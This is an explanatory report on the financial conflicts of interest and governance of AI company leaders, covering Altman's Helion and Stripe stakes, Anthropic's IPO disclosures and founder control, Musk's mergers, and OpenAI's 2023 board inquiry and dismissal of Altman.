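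The Journal reports that in the summer of 2025 Altman asked Stoke Space whether it would work with OpenAI on data centres in space, and proposed that OpenAI acquire the company or become its controlling shareholder. Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine. When the Journal asked about the plan in December, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active. Altman called the idea of data centres in space "ridiculous" in February 2026, but discussions about a rocket-launch agreement continued that year.

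Altman's private interest in the Stoke and Merge deals may go beyond money. Stoke competes with Musk's SpaceX and Merge with his brain-implant company Neuralink, and Musk was suing Altman at the time. A chief executive could want his company to back a rival's competitors for personal reasons even if he owns no shares in them, and a list of his shareholdings would not reveal that motive.

If OpenAI had been listed on a stock market, it would have had to disclose only some of these deals. The SEC's rule on related-party transactions would clearly have covered a purchase from Helion, since Altman owns far more than 10 per cent of it. Business with Stripe would probably have fallen below that threshold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also owns $471 million of Stripe, according to Ámbito, which brings the two men's combined stake to about $1.1 billion. That is well under 10 per cent of Stripe,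 which is worth many times $11 billion. Altman's board seat at Merge would not have triggered disclosure either.

### Helion and the $500 million proposal

Altman has backed Helion since 2014 or 2015, depending on the account. He brought the company into Y Combinator, became chairman of its board in 2015, and put $375 million into it in 2021, then his largest single investment. Helion has no revenue, and no company has yet shown that fusion can produce power at a commercially viable cost. Helion had said its seventh machine, Polaris, was on track to produce more electricity than it consumed in 2024, but the company missed that date.

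Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The companies signed a first agreement in 2024. Altman told the court that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion, and described the agreement as giving OpenAI the opportunity to do so later.

The larger proposal came when Helion was running short of cash and wanted to raise about $1 billion. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Altman proposed that OpenAI lead the round with roughly $500 million, at a price that would have valued Helion at about $35 billion. That would have been about six and a half times its January 2025 valuation of $5.4 billion.

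A short formula gives an estimate of what such a round would have been worth to Altman:

**paper gain = share held × rise in the company's value**

The first step is to check his share. He confirmed in court that he owned roughly a third of Helion, and court documents valued the stake at about $1.65 billion. Dividing $1.65 billion by $5.4 billion gives 30.6 per cent, which is close enough to his answer. With that share, the sum is:

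**30.6% × ($35 billion − $5.4 billion) = about $9 billion**

This is slightly too high if the $35 billion included the new investors' money, because the existing shares would then have been worth $34 billion and Altman's gain about $8.7 billion. Either way, by investing $500 million, OpenAI would have helped set a price that raised its chief executive's paper wealth by more than 17 times that amount.

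OpenAI's money would have gone to Helion, and Altman's $9 billion gain would have come from the deal putting a higher price on shares he already owned. He could not easily have turned that gain into cash, since a shareholder who tries to sell a third of a private company with no revenue may not find buyers at the latest price. OpenAI's own risk was overpaying for its stake, since its $500 million would have bought about 1.4 per cent of Helion.

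In a later round, in June 2026, Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026). At that price, a 1.4 per cent stake would have been worth about $220 million, less than half of what OpenAI would have paid for it. OpenAI's backing might have made Helion more valuable, but the staff who doubted the plan had good reason to.

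The June round still increased the value of Altman's stake. The $15.5 billion valuation included the new money, so the existing shares were worth about $15 billion. By the same formula, his stake rose by about $2.9 billion, to $4.6 billion. The Journal's estimate of at least $4.1 billion implies a gain of about $2.5 billion. By September the round had grown to $500 million, though Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*, reports doubts about Helion's timetable for supplying power to Microsoft, which it has promised to do by 2028.

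OpenAI refused to invest, but it signed a deal giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Supplying that much would take a hundred plants of the size Helion has agreed to develop for the steelmaker Nucor. The right to buy may cost OpenAI little if the plants are never built. Helion benefited immediately, because it cited the deal to investors while raising money, according to Mint. OpenAI's name helped to sell the shares, and Thrive Capital, which led the round, is also a large investor in OpenAI, so the June valuation is not an independent judgment of Helion's worth.

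### What recusal covers and misses

When Molo asked what Altman's recusal from the Helion dealings had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He said he had recused himself on both sides of the 2024 agreement and had not signed it. He also testified that he knew of a second agreement, from March 2026, but not its details. If his account is right, OpenAI kept him out of the formal decision fairly thoroughly.

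Altman's recusal did not cover suggesting deals, however. He suggested one in 2022 and, according to the Journal, did so again when he proposed the $500 million investment. He made the 2022 suggestion to the board itself, so the directors knew it came from him, as Delaware's amended safe harbour now requires. That is much better than making it quietly to a subordinate, but directors may still find it harder to reject an idea from the chief executive than one from a stranger.

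Altman also helps decide what OpenAI needs to buy. He acknowledged in court that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time there securing energy and computing power, and until March 2026 he did so while chairing the board of Helion, an energy company. He could recuse himself from a vote on Helion, but hardly from deciding how much electricity OpenAI will want in 2035, because that is a central part of his job. Plans to use more power improve the prospects of every company that hopes to supply it. This matters for safety because a chief executive with no shares in an AI developer can still profit from building faster.

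Even when Altman recuses himself, employees also still know that he has a stake in the supplier. The staff who assessed the Helion investment knew that he would not welcome a low opinion of its technology, and some were uneasy about the proposal itself. The doubters appear to have won, which is reassuring. But the case that reached the newspapers may not be typical, and an outsider can't tell how many smaller deals went through because nobody wanted to object.

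OpenAI's rules have even less effect on outside investors who want something from Altman. While SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to join Helion's January 2025 funding round. OpenAI's board had no vote on the Helion investment, so he had nothing to recuse himself from. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. Nobody has reported that Altman offered anything in return, and SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 invested in Helion again in 2026, so SoftBank may have just thought Helion was a good investment. But an investor negotiating with OpenAI had an obvious reason to stay on good terms with Altman.

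After Altman returned in 2023, OpenAI's new board said it had set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts of interest among directors and officers, and it strengthened its policy on them. It never published the details, so outsiders cannot check whether the policy requires Altman to report a proposal before he makes it, or whether it covers his husband's investments and his dealings with OpenAI's investors. A narrow recusal might be adequate if the policy covers these points.

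### Brockman's holdings and the Startup Fund

Greg Brockman has a much larger fortune than Altman, and most of it is in OpenAI. At the trial in May 2026, he confirmed that his stake was worth close to $30 billion, according to Drew in *Greg Brockman's Rough Day*. Musk's lawyer used the figure to suggest that Brockman was motivated by greed rather than OpenAI's mission. Forbes later estimated that Brockman owned just under 3 per cent of the company. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, 3 per cent is worth about $25.6 billion, which is roughly consistent with the figure he confirmed.

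Brockman also has interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. Besides his Stripe shares, he declared investments in Cerebras, Helion and the computing provider CoreWeave, together worth less than $5 million. He runs OpenAI's computing infrastructure, so he buys from the industry that Cerebras and CoreWeave belong to. The investments are tiny compared with his OpenAI stake, so he has little financial reason to harm OpenAI for their sake.

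Unusually, Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund but apparently did not stand to profit from it. OpenAI set up the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other outside partners. In February 2024 the news site Axios reported that Altman, not OpenAI, was the fund's legal owner. OpenAI replied that it had put the fund in his name as a temporary arrangement to get started quickly, and that he had no financial interest in it. A filing the next month showed that he had handed control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund.

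Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said that he had not told the board he owned the fund. If both she and OpenAI are right, he gained nothing from the arrangement but still should have told the board about it. Even without a share of the profits, whoever controls a fund can decide which start-ups get money.

### The case for Altman, and whether shares would help

Altman's strongest witness was Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board. He testified on 11 May 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" about his involvement in other companies, as well as proactive and transparent, according to Hindustan Times. Taylor was in a position to know what Altman had told the current board, but he was also defending that board's supervision. His testimony is little evidence of what happened before he took over. The directors of 2023 complained that Altman told them too little.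 Both accounts could be true if Altman became more open after those directors dismissed him.

Several facts support Taylor's account. OpenAI turned down the Helion investment, which suggests that Altman could not simply get his way. He left Helion's board in March 2026, saying that it was difficult to sit on both boards as the companies explored working together on a larger scale. His departure ended his duty of loyalty to Helion, which would have conflicted directly with his duty to OpenAI in any negotiation. He kept his shares, however, so his financial interest did not change.

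Altman also made some of his investments long before OpenAI bought anything from the companies. Someone who backs hundreds of start-ups and then runs one of the biggest buyers in technology will have stakes in some of its suppliers, whatever his intentions. Both points make it less likely that he chose these companies to profit from OpenAI's business, although he continued to invest after he became chief executive.

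Some of Altman's critics have motives of their own. Musk runs a competitor, and the officials who wrote to the SEC and to OpenAI about these deals in May 2026 were all Republicans, one of whom had supported Musk's work in government. A jury rejected Musk's claims that month, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*. The claims mainly concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, so the verdict does not establish whether each deal with Altman's companies was fair.

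Going without shares arguably also makes Altman more trustworthy, since he would lose little personally by delaying a dangerous model. The state attorneys general who wrote to the SEC made the opposite argument, that his interests had "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's financial performance. Company boards usually share their view and also stop chief executives from taking large stakes in other companies.

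Owning 3 per cent of OpenAI would only slightly reduce Altman's incentive to have it overpay Helion. Suppose OpenAI overpays by $100 million, moving that much value from OpenAI to Helion. Brockman, who owns about 3 per cent of OpenAI, loses $3 million and gains almost nothing through his tiny Helion stake. Altman loses almost nothing and gains about $30 million. If he also owned 3 per cent of OpenAI, he would lose $3 million but still come out about $27 million ahead. Shares would remove his incentive to overpay only if he owned as large a fraction of OpenAI as he does of Helion, a stake worth more than $250 billion at OpenAI's current valuation.

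Owning OpenAI shares might restrain Altman indirectly. A 3 per cent stake would be worth about $25 billion, so a scandal that cut OpenAI's value by one per cent would cost him $250 million. This would give him strong reasons both to avoid deals that look bad and to release products quickly. Selling his Helion shares would resolve the Helion conflict without giving him that incentive to release products quickly, though he would still have his other investments.

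Altman now says that refusing shares was a mistake. In a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026, he said his lack of equity had become a "big trust-destroying thing" because most people do not think about the world that way. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true" and added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world, according to Dina. In November he told the podcaster Raj Shamani that his reasons had seemed good at the time but that the choice had confused people, as Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports.

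He returned to the subject on 18 November at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, appearing with Brockman, who said he had urged Altman to take equity when they set up the company's structure. "I should have listened to Greg," Altman said, according to NDTV Profit, and he pointed to his years of running OpenAI as proof of his commitment. Altman treats the problem as one of appearances, in which people distrust a motive they don't recognise. But the directors of 2023 and the employees who worried about Helion were concerned more specifically that he could profit from the other side of OpenAI's deals, which he could still do if he had taken the shares.

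## What stock-market filings reveal at Anthropic, xAI and other developers

Since October 2026, anyone has been able to look up how many shares Anthropic's founders took in the company. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, amended it on 2 November and set a price of $83 a share on 18 November. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to report on its leaders every year.

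### What Anthropic's founders own

Before Anthropic's filing, outsiders knew little about its founders' stakes beyond Dario Amodei's remark on a podcast that the seven owned roughly equal shares. He was right, and each founder has about 240 million shares. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued each stake at $14 billion when the prospectus came out. At the offering price, each was worth about $20 billion.

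Each founder planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, or 1.4 per cent of their stake. Those shares would have brought in $250 million at $74 each, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and $280 million at the final price. The founders seem to have been almost the only existing shareholders who sold. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts the offering at 980 million shares, about 956 million of them new, which leaves 24 million from existing holders. The founders' planned sales add up to 23.6 million. The founders have agreed not to sell more for up to a year, so nearly all of their wealth still depends on Anthropic's share price.

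Each founder has also pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity, about $112 billion in total at the offering price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the pledges are not binding. If the founders keep them, the pledges weaken the charge that they are building AI to get rich. They do less about the conflict of interest, because a founder who wants to give $16 billion to charity still has a reason to want the shares to be worth that much, and delaying a model could reduce the amount the charities receive.

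Mint reports that a founder can sell or donate 98 per cent of the shares they held at the listing and still keep a vote among the founders, who jointly control the company. The remaining 2 per cent would be worth about $400 million at the offering price.

Amodei already has a small arrangement of this kind. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the prospectus's 33 exhibits include two irrevocable proxies, contracts in which two charities let Amodei vote their Anthropic shares and cannot withdraw that permission. The proxies cover 4,621,120 shares in donor-advised funds, according to Financial Express. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives up the assets and takes the tax deduction at once, then recommends over time which causes should get the money. The shares were worth about $384 million at the offering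 price but make up less than 0.1% of Class A, so they hardly add to Amodei's influence. Outsiders had no way to learn of the arrangement before the filing.

### What Anthropic pays the Amodeis

Anthropic had never had to publish its executives' pay. The prospectus gives it for 2025 in some detail, and Financial Express sets out the parts:

| 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Daniela Amodei, president |
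|---|---|---|
| **Salary** | $654,167 | $654,167 |
| **Restricted stock units** (shares that arrive in instalments) | $9.26 million | $9.26 million |
| **Options** (the right to buy shares at a fixed price) | $4.03 million | $4.03 million |
| **Share buyback in June 2025** | $1.15 million | $1.15 million |
| **Security** | $2.75 million | $1.29 million, including transport |
| **Private flights** | $97,055 | None |
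| **Retirement plan and other** | $14,625 | $14,000 |
| **Total** | $17.96 million | $16.41 million |

These totals greatly understate what the awards turned out to be worth, because companies report share awards at their estimated value on the grant date. The table lists Dario Amodei's 2025 awards at $13.29 million. At the offering price, his 1,717,000 stock units were worth $142.5 million, and his options to buy 992,500 shares at $2.38 each would bring a profit of $80 million. Together that is about $222 million, or 17 times the reported figure, if he stays long enough to collect all the units.

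The stock units' reported value works out at $5.39 a share, but the options Anthropic granted in the same month let him buy shares at less than half that price. Companies preparing to list often go back and raise the value of earlier awards in their accounts, which may explain the difference.

The awards for 2026 are larger. Each Amodei received 2,911,440 stock units in February and July, and 1,431,490 options at $17.66. By the same arithmetic, each person's awards come to about $335 million. Their salaries rose to $1.38 million. In October the company also paid $2.5 million in antitrust filing fees for each of them. These fees are due when a person's holding in a company grows large enough that the US government must review it.

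Even $335 million adds less than 2 per cent to a stake of $20 billion. The Amodeis' private interest in a decision about a model therefore comes mostly from the shares they have had for years, rather than from their pay. Anthropic forbids its executives to pledge their shares for loans or to hedge by buying protection against a fall in the price. This stops them from borrowing against their shares, as Altman has against his start-up shares, but also leaves them fully exposed if caution makes the share price fall.

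Companies may soon stop disclosing some of this information. In November 2026, the SEC proposed limiting pay tables to the chief executive and chief financial officer. Under the proposal, Anthropic could leave out Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board and runs the company with her brother, but would still have to report the pay of Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, who earned $720,250 in 2025. If the board decided that Dario Amodei's security was part of his job, Anthropic could probably leave out his flights too, because they cost less than the proposed $150,000 threshold.

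### Family ties and business partners

In January 2025 Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, to help shape its safety strategy, without announcing it. The public found out the next month from a Fortune article (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile, and a company spokesperson confirmed that he had joined the "technical staff".

Unlike a private company, a listed one must disclose related-party transactions under an SEC rule that covers what it pays an executive's spouse. Anthropic's prospectus also counts Karnofsky's options and stock units as part of his wife's holding. The company's filings can show what he is paid, but the rule does not require it to explain how much say he has over safety policy or whether his wife takes part in decisions about his work.

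Karnofsky was well qualified for the job. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, and had once sat on OpenAI's board. But he was helping to write Anthropic's safety policy while his household's fortune depended on its products, which a strict policy can delay. Anthropic's founders have the same conflict of interest whenever they discuss safety, so his hiring did not create it. Still, junior staff may find it harder to argue with the president's husband than with another newcomer.

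The disclosure rules do not cover another tie. Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep Anthropic's leaders to their mission, is a former managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. A shared former workplace is not a financial interest, and there is no sign that it has affected Shah's judgment. People who worry about AI risk have known one another for years, so a trust that wanted expertise in the subject would have struggled to avoid such links.

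The rule on related-party transactions can also cover large investors that sell to the company. Anthropic buys computing power from four of its investors (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Broadcom) and from SpaceX, whose subsidiary xAI is a competitor. Rijo reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt, at 9 per cent interest, instead of cash for chip rental. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on the company's revenue, which gives Anthropic's leaders a reason to sell more AI by a certain date. Knowing about this incentive would help in judging whether they released a model too early, but Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, as the SEC allows for terms that a company treats as confidential and not material.

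Anthropic was also late to publish the total of its contractual obligations. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* found that the table of these obligations was blank in the first confidential draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing of 26 October. The amendment of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. Investors had 16 days to consider it before Anthropic set its price. The table concerns Anthropic's finances more than its leaders' conduct, but few figures are more useful to outsiders judging how freely those leaders could choose to slow down.

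### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and two individual shares carry most of the power. Anthropic describes the arrangement as novel, and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that the company knows of no direct precedent among listed companies.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| **F** (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose only members are the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose |
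| **T** (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, with no vote on general matters |
| **A** | The public, employees, founders and other investors | One vote a share, 49.9 per cent of general votes in total |
| **E** | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| **N** | Mainly business partners that have invested | Almost nothing, though the shares usually become Class A when sold to an outsider |

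Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide an ordinary question. The two Amodeis need two of the other five to agree with them. Public shareholders cannot outvote Founder LLC even if they vote together, and issuing more shares does not dilute its voting power. Each founder also holds Class A shares that carry another 1.6 per cent of the general vote.

The trust is the only body outside the company that can choose most of the board. In 2023 it elected one of five directors and could not remove the chief executive, a spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It still cannot remove the chief executive directly, but it now elects four of the seven directors, which is a majority. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could ask those four directors to dismiss him, and could replace any who refused.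 The founders have no say in who holds those four seats.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer who follows AI safety, concludes that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. Anthropic described such a fail-safe in 2023, saying that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A fail-safe is sensible because the five trustees are unelected and could make a terrible mistake. But most employees own shares in Anthropic, as the founders do, so the people who can override the trust are those with the most to lose if it halts something profitable. Employees also lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival, according to Rijo, so those who leave for one in protest don't get a vote.

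Anthropic has tried to keep the trustees free of financial interests. They may not buy or hold its shares, and their pay may not depend on its profits or on anything it does. Financial Express reports that each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair $425,000. That is a lot for a part-time role, and because the money comes from the company they oversee, trustees who wanted to keep it might avoid a fight with the founders. But low pay would limit the job to people who are already rich. Anthropic paid the trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Fees for five trustees would account for only about $1.5 million of that, so the trust presumably has money to hire its own staff or advisers. It could hardly check what managers tell it without them.

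The directors the trust elects do not face the same restrictions. From 2027 a director who is not an employee will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, so the value of more than three quarters of the basic pay will depend on the share price. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan holds 176,050 shares, worth $14.6 million at the offering price. Liddell holds 9,410, and he and his wife told the company that they might buy up to $3 million more. Anthropic barred trustees from owning shares, and the same reasoning would seem to apply to the directors who look at safety most closely, although both men have substantial careers elsewhere and may not care much about these sums.

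The trust's power makes Anthropic a controlled company, and the company has used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL. This may not change much, because the founders can already decide who fills the three seats that the trust does not control. But such committees often also oversee a board's rules on conflicts of interest, which apply to her and her brother.

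Anthropic argues that founder control protects its mission from the stock market. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company's filing, a copy of which Reuters saw in September, called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company warned investors that its decisions might hurt the share price in the short, medium or long term. The structure also makes a hostile takeover harder, which a company might reasonably want if it thinks its product could be dangerous in the wrong hands. On the day of the listing, Amodei said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" and promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models.

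Ordinary investors can object that they put in most of the money but cannot remove anybody. People concerned about safety object that protection from shareholders allows the founders to be careful but does not require them to be. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and what the company would sacrifice for safety, and he takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down much unless its competitors do. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. If he is right, the trust might catch an executive who enriches himself but miss one who releases a model too soon.

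KSL reports that once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Shareholders would then need at least two annual elections to replace a majority of directors. Anthropic has also planned for what happens if the trust loses its share. Whoever ended up with that share, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, though those give them considerable discretion.

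### Musk's companies

Musk holds 85 per cent of the vote at SpaceX, which owns xAI, so he can settle almost any shareholder question alone, whereas seven people share that power at Anthropic. No outside trust elects SpaceX's directors.

xAI reached the stock market through two mergers between Musk's own companies. In March 2025 it combined with X, the social network he had bought in 2022, in an exchange of shares. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, again with shares, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk ran the companies on both sides each time. xAI had started out as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but gave up that status in 2024, so by then it had no stated public purpose that its directors had to weigh.

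When one person runs both companies in an exchange of shares, the valuations decide who gains. At the agreed figures, xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company:

**$250 billion ÷ ($1,000 billion + $250 billion) = 20%**

If xAI was really worth only $150 billion, the combined company would be worth $1,150 billion, and the one-fifth share that went to xAI's owners would be worth $230 billion. They would have gained $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's existing shareholders. Musk owned shares in both companies, so he would have made a net gain only if he owned a larger fraction of xAI than of SpaceX. It therefore matters who negotiated for each company and whether they could have refused him. Both companies were private when they merged, and neither had to disclose this to the public.

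A leader's private company can become partly visible when it trades with a listed one. Tesla, which has been listed since 2010, had already disclosed some of xAI's dealings this way. Its annual filing for 2024 reported just under $200 million of sales to xAI, mostly batteries, because Musk's interest in xAI made these related-party transactions. Tesla's policy is for its board's audit committee to review such deals. SpaceX's prospectus later showed the buyer's side, listing the purchases of trucks and batteries from Tesla.

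In January 2026 Tesla said that it had agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI on the same market terms as other investors. Two months earlier, its shareholders had voted on an advisory proposal to authorise such an investment. More votes were cast for it than against, but so many shareholders abstained that it did not pass under Tesla's rules. The investment became a stake in SpaceX soon afterwards, when SpaceX bought xAI. Tesla's shareholders learned of the investment within weeks, but SpaceX's outside investors could not have demanded such prompt disclosure of the xAI purchase.

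Musk's interests were hardest to see when he had the most public power. From January to May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's project to cut federal spending, while SpaceX held large contracts with NASA and the Pentagon. He served as a special government employee, a temporary post limited to 130 days a year. Senior federal officials normally publish a list of their assets, debts and outside positions. The White House said that because Musk took no salary, he would file a confidential version, which ethics officials can read but the public cannot.

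It is a crime for a federal employee, even a temporary one, to take a substantial part in a government matter that affects his own finances, unless he has a waiver. The White House said that Musk would step aside if he came across a conflict. This left him to make the first judgment about whether he had one, and outsiders had no list of his interests to check it against. Their information came mainly from Tesla's filings, which showed his shareholding and that he had pledged more than 200 million of the shares as security for personal debts. The public therefore knew more about Musk's position as head of Tesla than about his position as an official with a say over federal spending. xAI was private at the time, so it could leave its lenders, owners and government business undisclosed.

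### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI has a draft prospectus too, which it submitted confidentially in June 2026, but almost nobody outside the SEC and the company's advisers has seen it. OpenAI has since ruled out listing that year. If it drops its plan to list, the draft may never become public.

A published version of OpenAI's filing would have to cover Altman's stake in Helion and the power agreements, and would probably show, at least in outline, what OpenAI's conflict-of-interest procedure requires of him. SEC staff may already have commented on those passages, but their comments would normally become public only after a listing. For now, OpenAI's employees and customers still depend on court exhibits and newspapers for this information.

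Outsiders know less about Demis Hassabis's finances than about Amodei's, even though Hassabis's employer, Alphabet, has been listed since 2004. Listed companies report executives' pay in the proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Alphabet's proxy statement for 2025 covered its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and four other senior executives, but not Hassabis. Alphabet did not count him as an executive officer, so he did not have to report his trades in its shares, and the rule on related-party transactions did not apply to him.

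Demis Hassabis leads both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet set up to build on DeepMind's research. Isomorphic raised $600 million from outside investors in 2025. The two companies can use the same scientists' ideas and the same scarce computing power. Alphabet does not have to disclose whether Hassabis owns part of Isomorphic or who decides when both need the same resources. It could argue that he answers to Sundar Pichai, whose interests it does disclose. That argument is fair about money but weaker about safety, because Hassabis probably understands the models better than anyone above him.

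At Meta, the disclosure rules cover the person who makes the largest decisions about AI. Mark Zuckerberg makes them himself, and he is also chief executive and holds a majority of the votes. Meta's 2025 proxy statement reported a salary of $1 and about $27 million for his security and private travel, roughly ten times what Anthropic spent on Dario Amodei's.

Meta's duty to disclose is less clear for Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg hired in June 2025 to lead the company's AI work. He arrived as part of a deal in which Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, the company he had founded, and he stayed on Scale's board. Scale sells data for training AI models, and Meta had been one of its customers. If Meta regards Wang as an executive officer, it has to describe any deal with Scale in which he has a material interest; otherwise it can leave his interest out. His status depends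 on whether he makes policy for Meta as a whole, and Meta makes the initial judgment.

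## How boards investigate their own chief executives

Filings show what a leader owns, but little about whether he tells his colleagues the truth. Directors are usually the only people who can both demand answers from a chief executive and dismiss him if the answers are unsatisfactory. But they also depend on him for much of what they know about the company. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, agreed within five days to take him back, and then had lawyers review what had happened.

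### The steps of a board inquiry

No general law prescribes how a board must investigate its chief executive, but most inquiries follow a similar course. At each step, someone can stop the inquiry or influence its direction.

| Step | What usually happens | Who can block or shape it |
|---|---|---|
| **A concern reaches the directors** | An employee, executive or auditor complains | Staff who keep quiet because they fear for their jobs; the chief executive, who decides much of what directors hear |
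| **Directors gather evidence** | They collect messages and talk to staff | The chief executive, if he finds out early; former staff and outsiders, whom a board cannot force to talk |
| **Directors choose an investigator and a scope** | A committee of directors hires a law firm and tells it what to examine | The committee, which is the firm's client; anyone who had a say in choosing its members |
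| **The investigator reports** | The firm presents its findings on paper or aloud | The committee, which can ask for either |
| **The board decides what to publish** | It releases a full report, a summary or nothing | The directors and their lawyers, unless a court later orders the company to hand over documents |

### Sutskever's memos and the dismissal

OpenAI's board had six members in the autumn of 2023: Altman, Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever eventually raised concerns about Altman's leadership, but he testified that he had been thinking about them for about a year before the board dismissed Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. If a co-founder with a board seat waited that long, an ordinary employee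 might never have spoken up.

Sutskever gathered about 70 pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and phone pictures, and sent them to directors as disappearing messages. NDTV's *Pattern Of Lying* reports that the first item on his list was that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of...lying". In sworn testimony on 1 October 2025, he confirmed that his memo included screenshots (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He also wrote a memo about Brockman. A judge ordered him to produce it that month, noting that the board had reviewed it before dismissing Altman, according to MLex (2025).

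The memos alleged that Altman had offered two people the same job, told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream, and misled people about safety requirements, but they contained no single decisive proof. *OpenAI #16*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes Sutskever's conclusion that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any cognitive task a person can.) This kind of evidence is difficult for a board to use because a director who hears about one episode will probably dismiss it. Only somebody who works with the chief executive every day is likely to see enough episodes to suspect a pattern.

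Directors also discovered things Altman had not told them. Toner has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman never mentioned owning the OpenAI Startup Fund. An employee told McCauley that Microsoft had begun offering an early ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review. The board also found out that Altman had privately promised Brockman and Sutskever to resign as chief executive if they both wanted him to. Some people called this a "shadow board", because a board's main power is deciding whether to keep the chief executive. All three men confirmed the promise. Altman disputed that it was a secret deal to get the job, and said he became chief executive only because people asked him to. Brockman called the offer informal and "purely altruistic".

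On 17 November the four other directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them, and said this had hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). They gave almost nobody advance warning, which stopped Altman from organising against them but also kept them from interviewing many witnesses, preparing the staff or asking him for an explanation. They did not press him to admit a pattern of deception until a call after the dismissal. People on the call recalled him answering, "I can't change my personality", though Altman does not remember saying it.

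Witnesses at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit blamed the mistakes of OpenAI's directors on bad legal advice. Experts consulted for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. The directors might have done better to put Altman on leave while lawyers investigated, although his allies could still have campaigned for him.

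### How Altman returned

The directors quickly lost control of the dispute. Brockman resigned in protest, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. The investment firm Thrive Capital held back a deal that would have let employees sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion, and suggested the deal would go ahead only if Altman returned. Many employees therefore stood to lose money if he stayed away. Others may have trusted him more than directors who would not explain themselves. Even Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

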